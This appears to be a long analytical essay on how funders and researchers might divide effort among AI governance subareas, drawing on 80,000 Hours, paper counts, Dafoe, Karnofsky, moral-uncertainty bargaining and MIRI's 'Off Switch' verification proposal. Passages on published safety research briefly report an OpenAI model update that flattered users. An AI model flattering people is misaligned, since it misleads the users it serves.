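The formula w ln(b + x) gives absurd results for an empty area. When b is zero, the first unit of work has infinite marginal value however small the weight w, so every empty area would get a researcher before any occupied area got another. 80,000 Hours guards against this by assuming that at least $1 million already goes towards any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

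A more serious difficulty is that some work needs a team. Testing a way to verify an AI treaty might take hardware engineers, a cryptographer, a lawyer and a former weapons inspector, and none of them could do much alone. Suppose two areas have no researchers, and each needs eight before it produces anything. A funder who can pay for ten researchers would get nothing by putting five in each area, but would get a result by putting eight in one.

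Equalising marginal values can lead to the wrong allocation when each new person adds more than the last. For example, two areas might each produce a value of x², where x is the number of people working in the area. With five people in each, the marginal values are equal and the total value is 50. With all ten in one area, the total is 100. The even split gives the lowest total of any way to divide the ten people, even though it meets the condition for the best allocation.

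80,000 Hours thinks that problem areas rarely have increasing returns, except perhaps at very small scales, and that increasing returns are more common within organisations. This rule is a less reliable guide to AI governance than to global health. Some AI governance subareas are no bigger than one institute's team, so the small-scale exception may be quite common in the field.

Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem includes a threshold, but expected returns still diminish from the start because nobody knows where the threshold lies. A threshold is a reason to concentrate resources only if people know roughly where it is. Cotton-Barratt describes one such case, in which researchers must complete a long, predictable part of a task before the uncertain part can produce results. If a verification project must spend three years building a laboratory before anyone can run a test, one year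 of funding achieves very little, and the funder should either commit to more than three years or put the money elsewhere.

### Areas that others avoid for good reason

An area may be neglected because people looked at it and found nothing they could do. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if others have bad reasons for it, such as caring less about future generations. Its counterexample is ageing, which it links to almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think this is very hard.

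The tractability factor allows for this in principle, since a hopeless area scores close to zero, but tractability is hardest to judge where nobody has tried anything. Emptiness is some evidence that an area is hopeless. Suppose half of all areas are hopeless, and that 90% of hopeless areas and 30% of promising ones are empty. By Bayes' rule, an empty area is then 75% likely to be hopeless, so its expected tractability is half of what it was before we knew it was empty. That reduction is small compared with differences in neglectedness, which can easily be tenfold, so an empty area can still be the best choice.

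A record of failed attempts is a limited guide to whether more work on a problem would help. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu models a person who divides effort among several approaches to a problem, and points out that failure could mean either a bad idea or a hard problem. If two attempts to design a third-party audit of AI companies fail, a funder still doesn't know whether to try a third design or leave the area.

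Average odds can also mislead about how much another researcher would add. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) notes that middling odds of humanity achieving a great future may combine some credence that this is almost impossible with some credence that it is very easy. The same could be true of a treaty on AI. One person might put its chances at 50% because negotiators' work could tip the result either way. Another might say 50% because they think governments will either sign or refuse regardless of what researchers do, but don't know which. The second person should expect much less from an extra researcher.

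### Factors that move together

People often estimate the three factors separately, as if each could change without the others. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* questioned this with the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. Doubling funding from $100 million covers another 10% of the cost, while doubling it from $500 million covers the remaining half. Tractability is five times higher in the second case and neglectedness is a fifth as high, so another dollar does the same amount of good in both cases if progress is proportional to spending. A funder who updated neglectedness but kept the old estimate of tractability would wrongly conclude that the drug had become a poor investment.

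People who are keen on an area also tend to overestimate all three factors, so their errors are less likely to cancel out than independent errors would be. If each estimate is three times too high, the product is 27 times too high.

A similar error occurs when the weight and the number of researchers cover different scopes. In the worked example, verification has a weight of 3 and five existing researchers, which gives a marginal value of 0.6. Suppose only one of the five studies how to inspect data centres. Someone who gives inspection the weight of the whole area, but counts only that one researcher, gets a marginal value of 3. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to assess scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem. The formula also leaves out interactions between areas.

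### Counting papers

Expert surveys can provide ratings of importance and tractability. Neglectedness should be easier to establish because it depends on how much work exists, but someone still has to decide which work to count.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concern safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in *IEEE Access* (2026), uses the same papers.

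To find the papers, Strauss and colleagues searched the database OpenAlex for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model" or "transformer", and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight" then roughly halved the list. An OpenAI model read the remaining titles and abstracts, rejected about two thirds of the papers, and put each of the others into one of eight categories:

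- testing and evaluation
- alignment, which means getting a system to behave as people intend
- risks after deployment
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Each institution gets a share of a paper equal to its share of the authors, which avoids counting joint papers several times. On this count, the universities published 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing and did little on policy or on risks after deployment, while the universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities', but the number of papers is more useful for judging neglectedness because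 it is a closer measure of effort, while citations measure influence.

Strauss and colleagues separately searched all the generative AI papers for eight topics they considered high-risk once a system is in use.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
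| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Influence on users, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

In total, they put these at 217 university papers and 67 company papers, or 6% of the universities' output and 4% of the companies'. None of the papers on influencing users dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

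The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, not just their safety papers, but it is easy to misread. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the AI Disclosures Project, the group behind the study, says that 96% of the companies' "safety" work stops before deployment. But the companies published only 255 safety papers on the adjusted count, and 67 papers would be about a quarter of those if all 67 were about safety. Applying the last column of the table to each row suggests that about 114 of the 693 safety papers from companies and universities together dealt with one of the eight topics. That is 16%, which is still a small share but four times the headline figure.

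The count has other limits for anyone choosing among subareas of AI governance. Strauss and colleagues use "AI governance" mainly to mean technical and applied research on safety and reliability, and policy is only one of their eight categories. They left out independent institutes such as GovAI, government bodies, and every university outside the United States. An academic paper on crisis stability would count only if its title or abstract mentioned language models or a similar term. The classifier gave each paper a single category, so several papers on flattery and persuasion went under alignment or other categories. Strauss and colleagues note that a paper by OpenAI with about 13,000 citations appears to be missing.

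Companies also do more research than they publish. After users complained in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered them, OpenAI wrote that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its deployment process. A count of published papers would miss that work until OpenAI released it. The data also stop in March 2025, so they give little information about recent areas. For instance, Strauss and colleagues found hardly any company research on the safety of AI agents, but a year later there were already literature reviews on the governance of agents.

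### Counting people and money

Headcounts can include people who don't publish. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations and estimates the staff of each. Its total for non-technical AI safety is about 500 full-time equivalents across 49 organisations, with growth of roughly 30% a year. It counts policy, governance and advocacy as non-technical work, so the 500 include staff at campaign groups and at the European AI Office, which is a regulator.

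Readers of the analysis found both undercounting and overcounting. One pointed out that many people work on AI safety at organisations that don't use the label, and that Chinese groups were missing. Another, who worked at an institute listed with 25 people, guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. The total might be far too high or far too low, and nobody can tell which from the comments.

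The bigger problem for choosing among subareas is that the total doesn't show how many of the 500 study verification, crisis stability or labour markets. A funder who wanted real values of b for the worked example would have to collect them area by area, and the values would soon be out of date. An area whose workforce grew 30% a year would double in size in under three years and lose nearly a quarter of its neglectedness each year. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, treats expected growth of this kind as one reason to prefer early work.

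Figures for money are weaker still. *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary source, puts total philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110–130 million. This includes technical research as well as governance, but excludes government and company spending. It is at least consistent with the headcount, which comes to about 1,100 when about 600 technical staff are added to the 500. On 80,000 Hours' scale, $100 million a year is equivalent to about 1,000 full-time staff.

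### Scoring neglect by judgement

An alternative to counting is to ask whether an area has made enough progress. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, did this for ten areas of technical research, scoring how neglected each was in 2015 and 2020 and forecasting a score for 2030. He also scored how much each area helps existential safety, meaning preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. The table shows six of the ten areas, with all scores out of 10.

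| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (explaining how a model works) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
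| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and they record one person's view before chatbots became mass-market products. They are mainly of interest now because they show how neglect can change over time. Critch judged that all ten areas had become less neglected between 2015 and 2020, and he expected this to continue in all of them. In 2020, interpretability and accountability had equal scores for helpfulness and were only a point apart on neglect. But he expected interpretability to attract far more work over the next decade, which gave someone choosing a ten-year career a reason to prefer accountability.

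He expected little neglect of research on keeping systems reliable in changing conditions, because companies need it to sell products. Strauss and colleagues also attribute the gaps they found to commercial incentives, since companies gain little from publishing evidence that their products do harm.

Critch's scores cannot simply replace b in the formula. They rate whether progress is adequate, which depends on how much progress the world needs, so they already include a judgement of importance. Multiplying them by a separate importance score would count part of that judgement twice.

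### Why a gap is not yet a priority

A gap in the literature is evidence that a topic is neglected, which is only one of the three factors. A topic may have no papers because it is too trivial to fund. To justify prioritising a gap, someone has to show that the problem matters, that more work would help, and that others have neglected it for bad reasons.

Strauss and colleagues argue for most of this. They say the neglected risks are already serious, citing nearly thirty copyright lawsuits against AI developers and other lawsuits accusing Character.ai of designing chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They attribute the neglect to companies' fear of liability and to competition. The second explanation is open to dispute. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom the AI Disclosures Project quotes, thought the flattering GPT-4o update was an honest technical mistake rather than a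 result of commercial incentives.

Tractability is the weakest part of Strauss and colleagues' case for adding researchers to this area, as their own evidence shows. Companies hold the records of how people use deployed systems, while outsiders have to rely on press reports and small sets of released chats. One more academic with the same poor data might add very little, so Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies give outside researchers access to the records, with legal protection for both sides. If they are right, additional effort should go first to securing that access, which would make later studies more valuable.

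Percentages can also make a gap look bigger than it is. Neglectedness depends on the absolute amount of work, so an area with 4% of a huge literature may be more crowded than one with 40% of a tiny literature. In the table of topics, the count of five papers on copyright is a better guide to neglectedness than any of the percentages.

### Work under other labels

Even an absolute count can be far too low if it covers only people who describe their work as AI governance. Antitrust lawyers study the market power of technology companies, and security scholars have long studied what makes nuclear crises escalate. Much of what they know applies to AI, but it appears in their own journals under their own keywords. None of the counts above would include a deterrence scholar who writes one article about automated early warning and never mentions language models.

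80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. It thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, which is far larger than research aimed at ageing itself. It advises counting only direct effort under neglectedness, then lowering the estimate of tractability because indirect work has already used up many of the promising approaches. A funder could instead count the indirect work at a discount. Either method is sound, but using both would adjust for the indirect work twice.

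The size of the correction can change the decision. In the worked example, all ten new units went to verification because only five people worked on it. Suppose fifteen arms-control scholars also study how states check on each other, and a third of their work carries over to AI. The existing work on verification is then 10 units instead of 5, and the best split of the ten new units is 8.75 for verification and 1.25 for crisis stability. If all of the scholars' work carries over, the existing work is 20 units, and risk management should get 5 of the new units and the other two areas 2.5 each. These cases differ only in the estimate of how much of the scholars' work carries over. A funder could improve that estimate with little effort by asking a few of them what they work on before hiring anyone.

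## Reasons to spread attention over several areas

The calculations in the last section treated the weight of each area as known. But the weights depend on what kind of technology AI turns out to be, and well-informed people disagree about that. Dafoe therefore recommends a broad portfolio, in which the field as a whole supports many areas at once.

### Dafoe's argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

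1. Each of the three perspectives on advanced AI (superintelligence, an ecology of many systems, and a general purpose technology) has some value.
2. Nobody knows which of the dynamics they describe will be most critical.
3. The best investments differ from one perspective to another.
4. So the field should support a broad and diverse range of work.

People who care most about human extinction have a reason to doubt the first premise, since the superintelligence perspective describes the most direct route to extinction. Dafoe answers that indirect causes can matter as much as direct ones. He notes that policies to reduce smoking can do more to prevent cancer than investments in chemotherapy. One of his examples for AI is political manipulation that leaves democracies less able to deliberate and therefore to govern advanced AI.

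The third premise is easier to accept, because helping the few groups likely to build superintelligence would do little about AI's effects on labour markets or armies.

Even if all three premises are true, they justify spreading attention only with a further premise, such as diminishing returns. Suppose a funder gives the three perspectives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each researcher does one unit of good if they work on the right one and none otherwise. Ten researchers on the most likely perspective do 5 units of expected good, while splitting them five, three and two does 2.5 + 0.9 + 0.4, or 3.8. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to spread them. But if the good done grows with the square root of the number of researchers on the right perspective, the split does 1.9 units of expected good and concentration does 1.6.

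Dafoe also wants the community to build a Metropolis, with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated Island. This metaphor combines two choices that a field could make separately: how many topics to study and how closely to work with outsiders. A group could study only superintelligence and have excellent contacts in government, or study twenty topics and talk only to itself. The case for connections is easier to make, because consulting a deterrence scholar costs much less than employing one.

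### The case for concentration

Dafoe concedes that the case for breadth weakens if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. The priority would then be to help the groups most likely to build it have the best possible culture, organisation, safety expertise and infrastructure.

One argument against spreading attention is that the stakes in one area could be high enough to outweigh doubts about whether they are real. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sets out this argument in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) before giving his reasons against acting on it. If a worldview implies that one kind of work is 10,000 times as valuable as the alternatives, a 1% chance that the worldview is right still makes the work 100 times as valuable in expectation. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely can therefore still put all their effort into preparing for it.

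Work on other problems might also be worth little unless work on keeping control of a superintelligence succeeds. If people lose control, it will hardly matter whether the market for AI was competitive. If they keep control, they may have much better tools for dealing with unemployment or surveillance.

Time may also be short, and people can become useful sooner in a narrower field. An economist who needs three years to learn about nuclear command and control cannot help with decisions that governments make within two years.

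Finally, covering many areas leaves less effort for each. If twenty researchers each work on a different area, none has a colleague who can check their work, and none can do a job that needs a team. Senior people have to supervise work on subjects they barely know. Officials who receive recommendations on twenty topics may act on the easiest ones instead of the most important.

The first two considerations, which are about stakes, depend on how far a funder trusts a very large ratio that nobody can measure. The argument from time depends on a forecast. Dilution is a problem however AI turns out, but mainly for small organisations, because a field of several hundred people can staff more than one team.

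### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) defend nearly the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may transform society, but expect this to happen gradually. A Berkman Klein Center notice for one of Narayanan's talks, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explains that this view rests on a distinction between AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow. In conference slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades.

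If this is right, mass surveillance, inequality and the concentration of power deserve far more attention than catastrophic accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results, as a *speculative* risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends mostly on events that have yet to happen, so observation today cannot remove the uncertainty.

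A risk that is speculative in this sense still has some weight. Being speculative may even strengthen the case for researching it, since a study is worth more when it could settle a question.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the disagreement to last, and they do not ask policymakers to adopt their view and ignore the other one. They doubt that compromise between policies will resolve the disagreement, because a defence against one danger can increase the other. Limiting who can obtain powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market. Encouraging companies to release their models openly would do the reverse.

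They also reject weighing policies by the probability of each outcome. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but neither method works for AI catastrophe. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor list open models separately, since these would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still promote open models for now, but cautiously and while preparing to change course.

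Research is one area where Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is healthy. Researchers can study how criminals actually use AI while others study deceptive AI systems, but a government can't restrict open models without undermining a policy of promoting them. People who cannot agree on a law can therefore still agree on a research portfolio. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for the questions they consider important, and they recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing views run a study together.

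However, choosing the more robust project can mean doing less good in expectation. Suppose one project does 3 units of good whichever view is right, and another does 10 units if superintelligence is coming and none otherwise. The first is more robust, but a funder who thinks superintelligence has an even chance of coming would expect 5 units from the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the even chance. But a funder with one budget still has to decide how much to give each project, and it is hard to see how to do that without judging which view is more likely.

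### Risk, complements and substitutes

Investors spread their money over many companies partly because they fear ruin, but this reason does not apply to a funder who only counts expected good. Suppose that each of two areas has a 50% chance of success, and that success does 10 units of good if the area got the whole budget and 5 if it got half. The expected good is 5 units whether the funder backs one area or splits the budget equally. Splitting makes the result less variable, but as Karnofsky points out, a philanthropist who achieves nothing faces no penalty comparable to bankruptcy.

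Human extinction would be ruin of a different kind, but a calculation of expected good already includes it. A funder who wants to minimise the risk of extinction should fund whatever reduces that risk most, which may be a single area.

Variety can help a funder test its judgement, a practical benefit that is easy to confuse with safety. A funder who backs one long shot with a 10% chance of success will probably fail and learn little about whether its judgement was sound. With ten independent long shots at the same odds, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. Karnofsky values this because it would help Open Philanthropy and others assess its record. He admits that the benefit is limited because the number of bets is small and the same people choose all of them.

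A stronger reason to spread attention is that some areas are complements, meaning that work on one makes work on the other more valuable. In an extreme case, the total value is *xy*, where *x* and *y* are the amounts of work in the two areas. Splitting ten units of work evenly then gives a value of 25, splitting them 9 and 1 gives 9, and putting all ten in one area gives 0. This reason applies even to someone who is indifferent to risk.

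Verification and international coordination, Dafoe's example, may depend on each other in this way. Governments may not trust a treaty enough to sign it if they can't check compliance, and even an excellent inspection method may go unused without a treaty. A funder who believes both claims should want some work in each area.

Areas that complement each other can need unequal shares of the work. If the value is *x*²*y*, the best split gives two thirds to the first area and one third to the second. In general, when the value is a product of powers, each area's share should be proportional to its exponent.

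If two areas are perfect substitutes, the advice is the opposite. Suppose the value is 3*x* + 2*y*. Each unit then does more good in the first area, however many are already there, so all ten should go to it. This gives 30, compared with 25 for an even split. Real areas can be both substitutes and complements. Dafoe treats safety research and efforts to reduce racing between developers as substitutes, but he also says that a better understanding of competition could help researchers focus their safety work, which makes the two areas complements. Which effect is larger probably depends on the projects.

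Most pairs of areas lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the total value is 3*x* + 2*y* + *cxy*, where *x* and *y* are the units of work given to each area and *c* measures how much the areas help each other. With ten units, the second area should get some of the work only if *c* is greater than 0.1. If *c* is 0.2, it should get a quarter, which raises the total value from 30 to 31.25. A weak connection therefore justifies a small shift at most, and the gain may not make up for the effort of entering a new area.

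No one has estimated *c* for verification and coordination, or for any other pair of areas in AI governance. Dafoe's examples are good evidence that *c* is above zero for some pairs, but they do not show that it is large, or that areas with no obvious connection help each other.

### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky defended a broader kind of spreading, *worldview diversification*, as policy for Open Philanthropy. It means putting significant resources, though not necessarily equal amounts, behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. He uses *worldview* to mean a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate)" beliefs that favour one kind of giving. One might favour proven health charities for the world's poor, another farm animal welfare, and another the prevention of global catastrophes. Disagreements between worldviews can involve facts, morals and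 methods at once.

Karnofsky thinks the policy makes sense when there is strong uncertainty between worldviews and strongly diminishing returns within each. In 2016, when far fewer people worked on AI risk, his rough guess was that a cause such as the risks of advanced AI could make good use of tens of millions of dollars a year. Beyond that point, he guessed, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much.

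Suppose there are ten worldviews, the best is five times as good as each of the others, and putting the whole budget into one does twice as much good as putting in a tenth. An even split then does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting everything into the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10. If the best is *k* times as good as each of the others, an even split does *k* + 9 units and concentration does 2*k*, so they are equal when *k* is 9. When *k* is 10,000, concentration does almost twice as much good as an even split. With only three worldviews and returns that fall at the same rate, the break-even point is about 5. An uneven split could do better than either, but these figures show roughly how confident someone has to be before concentration becomes attractive.

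Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He thinks the plausible ones are closer in value than they look, partly because any of them could be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. He imagines that one of the ten is really worth 1,000 units and another nothing, but nobody knows which ones. Each ordinary worldview then has an expected value of about 101 units and the favourite about 104, so the favourite's fivefold lead almost disappears. Splitting evenly among the ten would do about 1,011 units of good, while putting everything into the favourite would do about 208.

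The sizes of these hidden errors are invented, and different sizes would change the result. If mistakes were just as common but no worldview was ever much better than it looked, the favourite would keep most of its lead. The example supports spreading attention only for someone who thinks a neglected worldview might turn out to be extraordinarily valuable.

Another of Karnofsky's arguments does not require comparing worldviews. He imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will support everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, the rich person would achieve about half as much by their own values as they could have without the agreement, but the others would gain far more than the rich person lost.

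Having staff in several causes also gives a funder *option value*, the benefit of being able to change course later. If Open Philanthropy changed its mind after ten years about which worldview is best, it would already have staff with experience in the relevant causes and could expand quickly.

### Three rules for dividing a budget

Karnofsky did not work out how much each worldview should get. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this question, about people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% confidence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change.

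| Rule | Health | Future generations | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 100% | 0% | It needs an exchange rate between theories |
| Split in proportion to confidence | 60% | 40% | The two gifts may cancel each other out |
| Bargain | 60% in the simplest case | 40% in the simplest case | The answer depends on how she groups her decisions |

In the first row, a dollar is assumed to do five times as much good for the cause a theory favours as for the other cause. If *h* is the percentage that goes to health, the gift is worth 100 + 4*h* on the health theory and 500 − 4*h* on the other theory. Weighting these values by 60% and 40% gives an expected value of 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when everything goes to health.

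This result depends on treating a unit of good as the same size on both theories. If a unit on the future-generations theory counts for twice as much, the expected value becomes 460 − 0.8*h*, and all the money should go to future generations. It is unclear whether any fact determines the right exchange rate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, also mention the charge of fanaticism, which is that a theory with enormous stakes can determine the decision even if hardly anyone believes it.

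Splitting in proportion avoids both problems. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find it intuitive and say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But they show that it can waste all of a donor's money. In their example, a donor is torn between a theory that more births are good and a theory that they are bad. Half the money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, so the two gifts cancel out. Supporters of either theory would rather have spent the money on malaria bed nets.

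A funder in AI governance could make the same mistake by paying one group to campaign for open models and another to campaign against them. Both groups might prefer that the money go to whistleblower protection. The rule also doesn't help when a choice is all or nothing, such as whether to support a particular bill.

The bargaining rule imagines a delegate for each theory, with more leverage for theories in which the banker has more confidence. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, the delegates choose the option that maximises

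(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^0.6 × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^0.4

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the option on the two theories, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their values if the delegates fail to agree. If value rises in a straight line with money and failure means the worst result for each side, the product is highest at 60% for health. If value on the health theory rises only with the square root of the money, health gets 43%. The health delegate gains less from pushing for a large share, so the best bargain moves towards the other side.

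The delegates can make deals, so they could agree on bed nets instead of cancelling each other out. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, each delegate enters negotiations with a share of the resources proportional to confidence in their theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that nobody can observe what would happen if imaginary delegates failed to agree, so whoever uses the rule has to choose *d*₁ and *d*₂. The result also depends on how decisions are grouped, which causes more trouble. They describe Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing extinction. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. If her delegates bargain over each decision separately, the rule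 tells her to toss a coin for both. If they bargain over both together, each gives way on the issue it considers less important, so she refuses to kill and gives the money to preventing extinction. A funder would likewise get different answers from bargaining over each grant separately than from bargaining over the whole year's budget.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of maximising expected value to a bargaining approach. Their published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which is better.

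All this work concerns moral uncertainty, while Dafoe's three perspectives differ mainly about facts, such as how fast AI will develop and how many systems will matter. This makes it harder to justify a proportional split between them. Lloyd thinks such splits look irrational when the uncertainty is factual. He cites evidence that investors offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four fifths of their savings in bonds, and that investors offered the reverse often put four fifths in shares. A funder who gave every subarea the same amount could be criticised for the same reason, because dividing one subarea into four would quadruple its budget. When disagreements are factual, diminishing returns and complements are better reasons to spread attention.

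### How a field can be broad when its members are not

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asked how a scientific community should divide itself between rival methods. He found that the community can do best when some scientists use the less promising method, even though each would choose the other method if they considered only which was more likely to work.

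For example, suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem. Method A has a 60% chance of being the right approach and method B has a 40% chance. Each scientist who uses the right method has an independent 30% chance of solving the problem. If all ten use A, the chance that someone solves it is 58%. If six use A and four use B, the chance is 83%, the highest possible with any split.

Kitcher argued that a desire for credit can help bring about such a division. If the scientists who use the successful method have equal chances of winning a prize, method A becomes less attractive as more people join it, because each faces more competition. In this example, the scientists would settle at seven on A and three on B, with an 81% chance of success, without anyone having to plan the split or be modest about their own favourite method.

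Unlike the scientists in this example, researchers in AI governance don't know with any confidence how promising each subarea is or how many people are working on it. There may also be no prize for being one of the few people in a neglected subarea.

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists exploring a map. Each point on the map represents an approach to a topic, and its height represents the significance of what a scientist would learn from that approach. The scientists can see only the points around them. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. Mavericks did much better than followers, and adding a few mavericks to a group of followers helped the group make progress.

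Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions and argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best way to search. Johanna Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, changed some of the model's less plausible assumptions and found that a mixture of explorers and followers did have benefits, provided the scientists were flexible enough and knew enough about what others were doing.

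None of these models contains data about real research fields, so a funder cannot use them to decide how many people should work on antitrust. Kitcher's argument is still useful because it distinguishes the breadth of a field from the breadth of each member's work. In his two-method example, the community covers both methods even though each scientist uses only one.

Even when two areas are complements, an institute can do best by specialising. Suppose two researchers work on verification and eight on coordination, the value of their work is the product of the two numbers, and an institute can hire four more people. If it hires two for each area, the value is 4 × 10 = 40. If it hires all four for verification, the value is 6 × 8 = 48. Both areas matter, but hiring only for verification is better because it makes the field as a whole more balanced.

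Karnofsky thinks his policy makes sense only at a large scale, not for someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year. A single researcher is in much the same position. Open Philanthropy covered a broad range of causes, but largely through specialists. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full time on each cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough about it to give informed feedback, and expected rapidly diminishing returns from adding more people.

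The specialists still have to know something about one another's work. An engineer who designs inspections needs to know what access a government would allow, and a diplomat who drafts a treaty needs to know what an inspector could detect. If they never talk, the engineer may spend years on a method that no state would accept, and the field will have put resources into both areas without getting the benefit of combining them.

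## Choosing areas by working back from a goal

The methods so far start with a list of areas and estimate the value of each. Another approach is to start with the outcome someone wants, work out what would have to happen first, and fund research on whatever is missing. This makes a long list easier to handle, because an area needs attention only if it helps to reach the goal. But it requires knowing a good deal about how to reach it.

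### Intermediate goals and theories of victory

An *intermediate goal* is more specific than reducing AI risk but less specific than a particular intervention. One example is enabling governments to check whether a rival is training a prohibited AI system. Preventing war is too broad to be an intermediate goal, and installing a power meter at one data centre is too narrow. People have *strategic clarity* when they have good reason to believe that particular intermediate goals are worth pursuing.

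A *theory of victory* links such goals to a final outcome. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argues that AI governance should aim for existential security, a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. It calls such a state an endgame. According to notes by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, a theory of victory combines an endgame with a plausible strategy for reaching it, and should hold up across a range of possible futures.

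Convergence Analysis takes the idea of an endgame from chess, where the champion José Raúl Capablanca advised players to study endings before anything else. Players can work out which chess endings win because the rules are fixed and few pieces remain. But nobody has seen how a transition to advanced AI ends, and people disagree about which outcomes would count as winning.

### From a final aim to a research question

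Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, provide enough detail to follow one chain all the way down. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The chain runs as follows:

1. The final aim is to avoid human extinction and other catastrophes from AI.
2. To achieve this, the world should halt the development of the most advanced AI until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely.
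3. Governments do not yet want a halt, so the intermediate goal is to build the means to carry one out later. Barnett and Scher call these technical, legal and institutional means an *Off Switch*.
4. A halt will last only if governments can detect violations. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are fairly easy to find and count, so governments could watch the chips.
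5. The same chips also have harmless uses. Governments therefore need to know what a data centre is doing as well as where it is.
6. This leads to a research question: what is the least an inspector with little access would have to measure to know that a data centre is not being used for dangerous AI development? Possible answers include its power consumption and limits on the connections between its chips.

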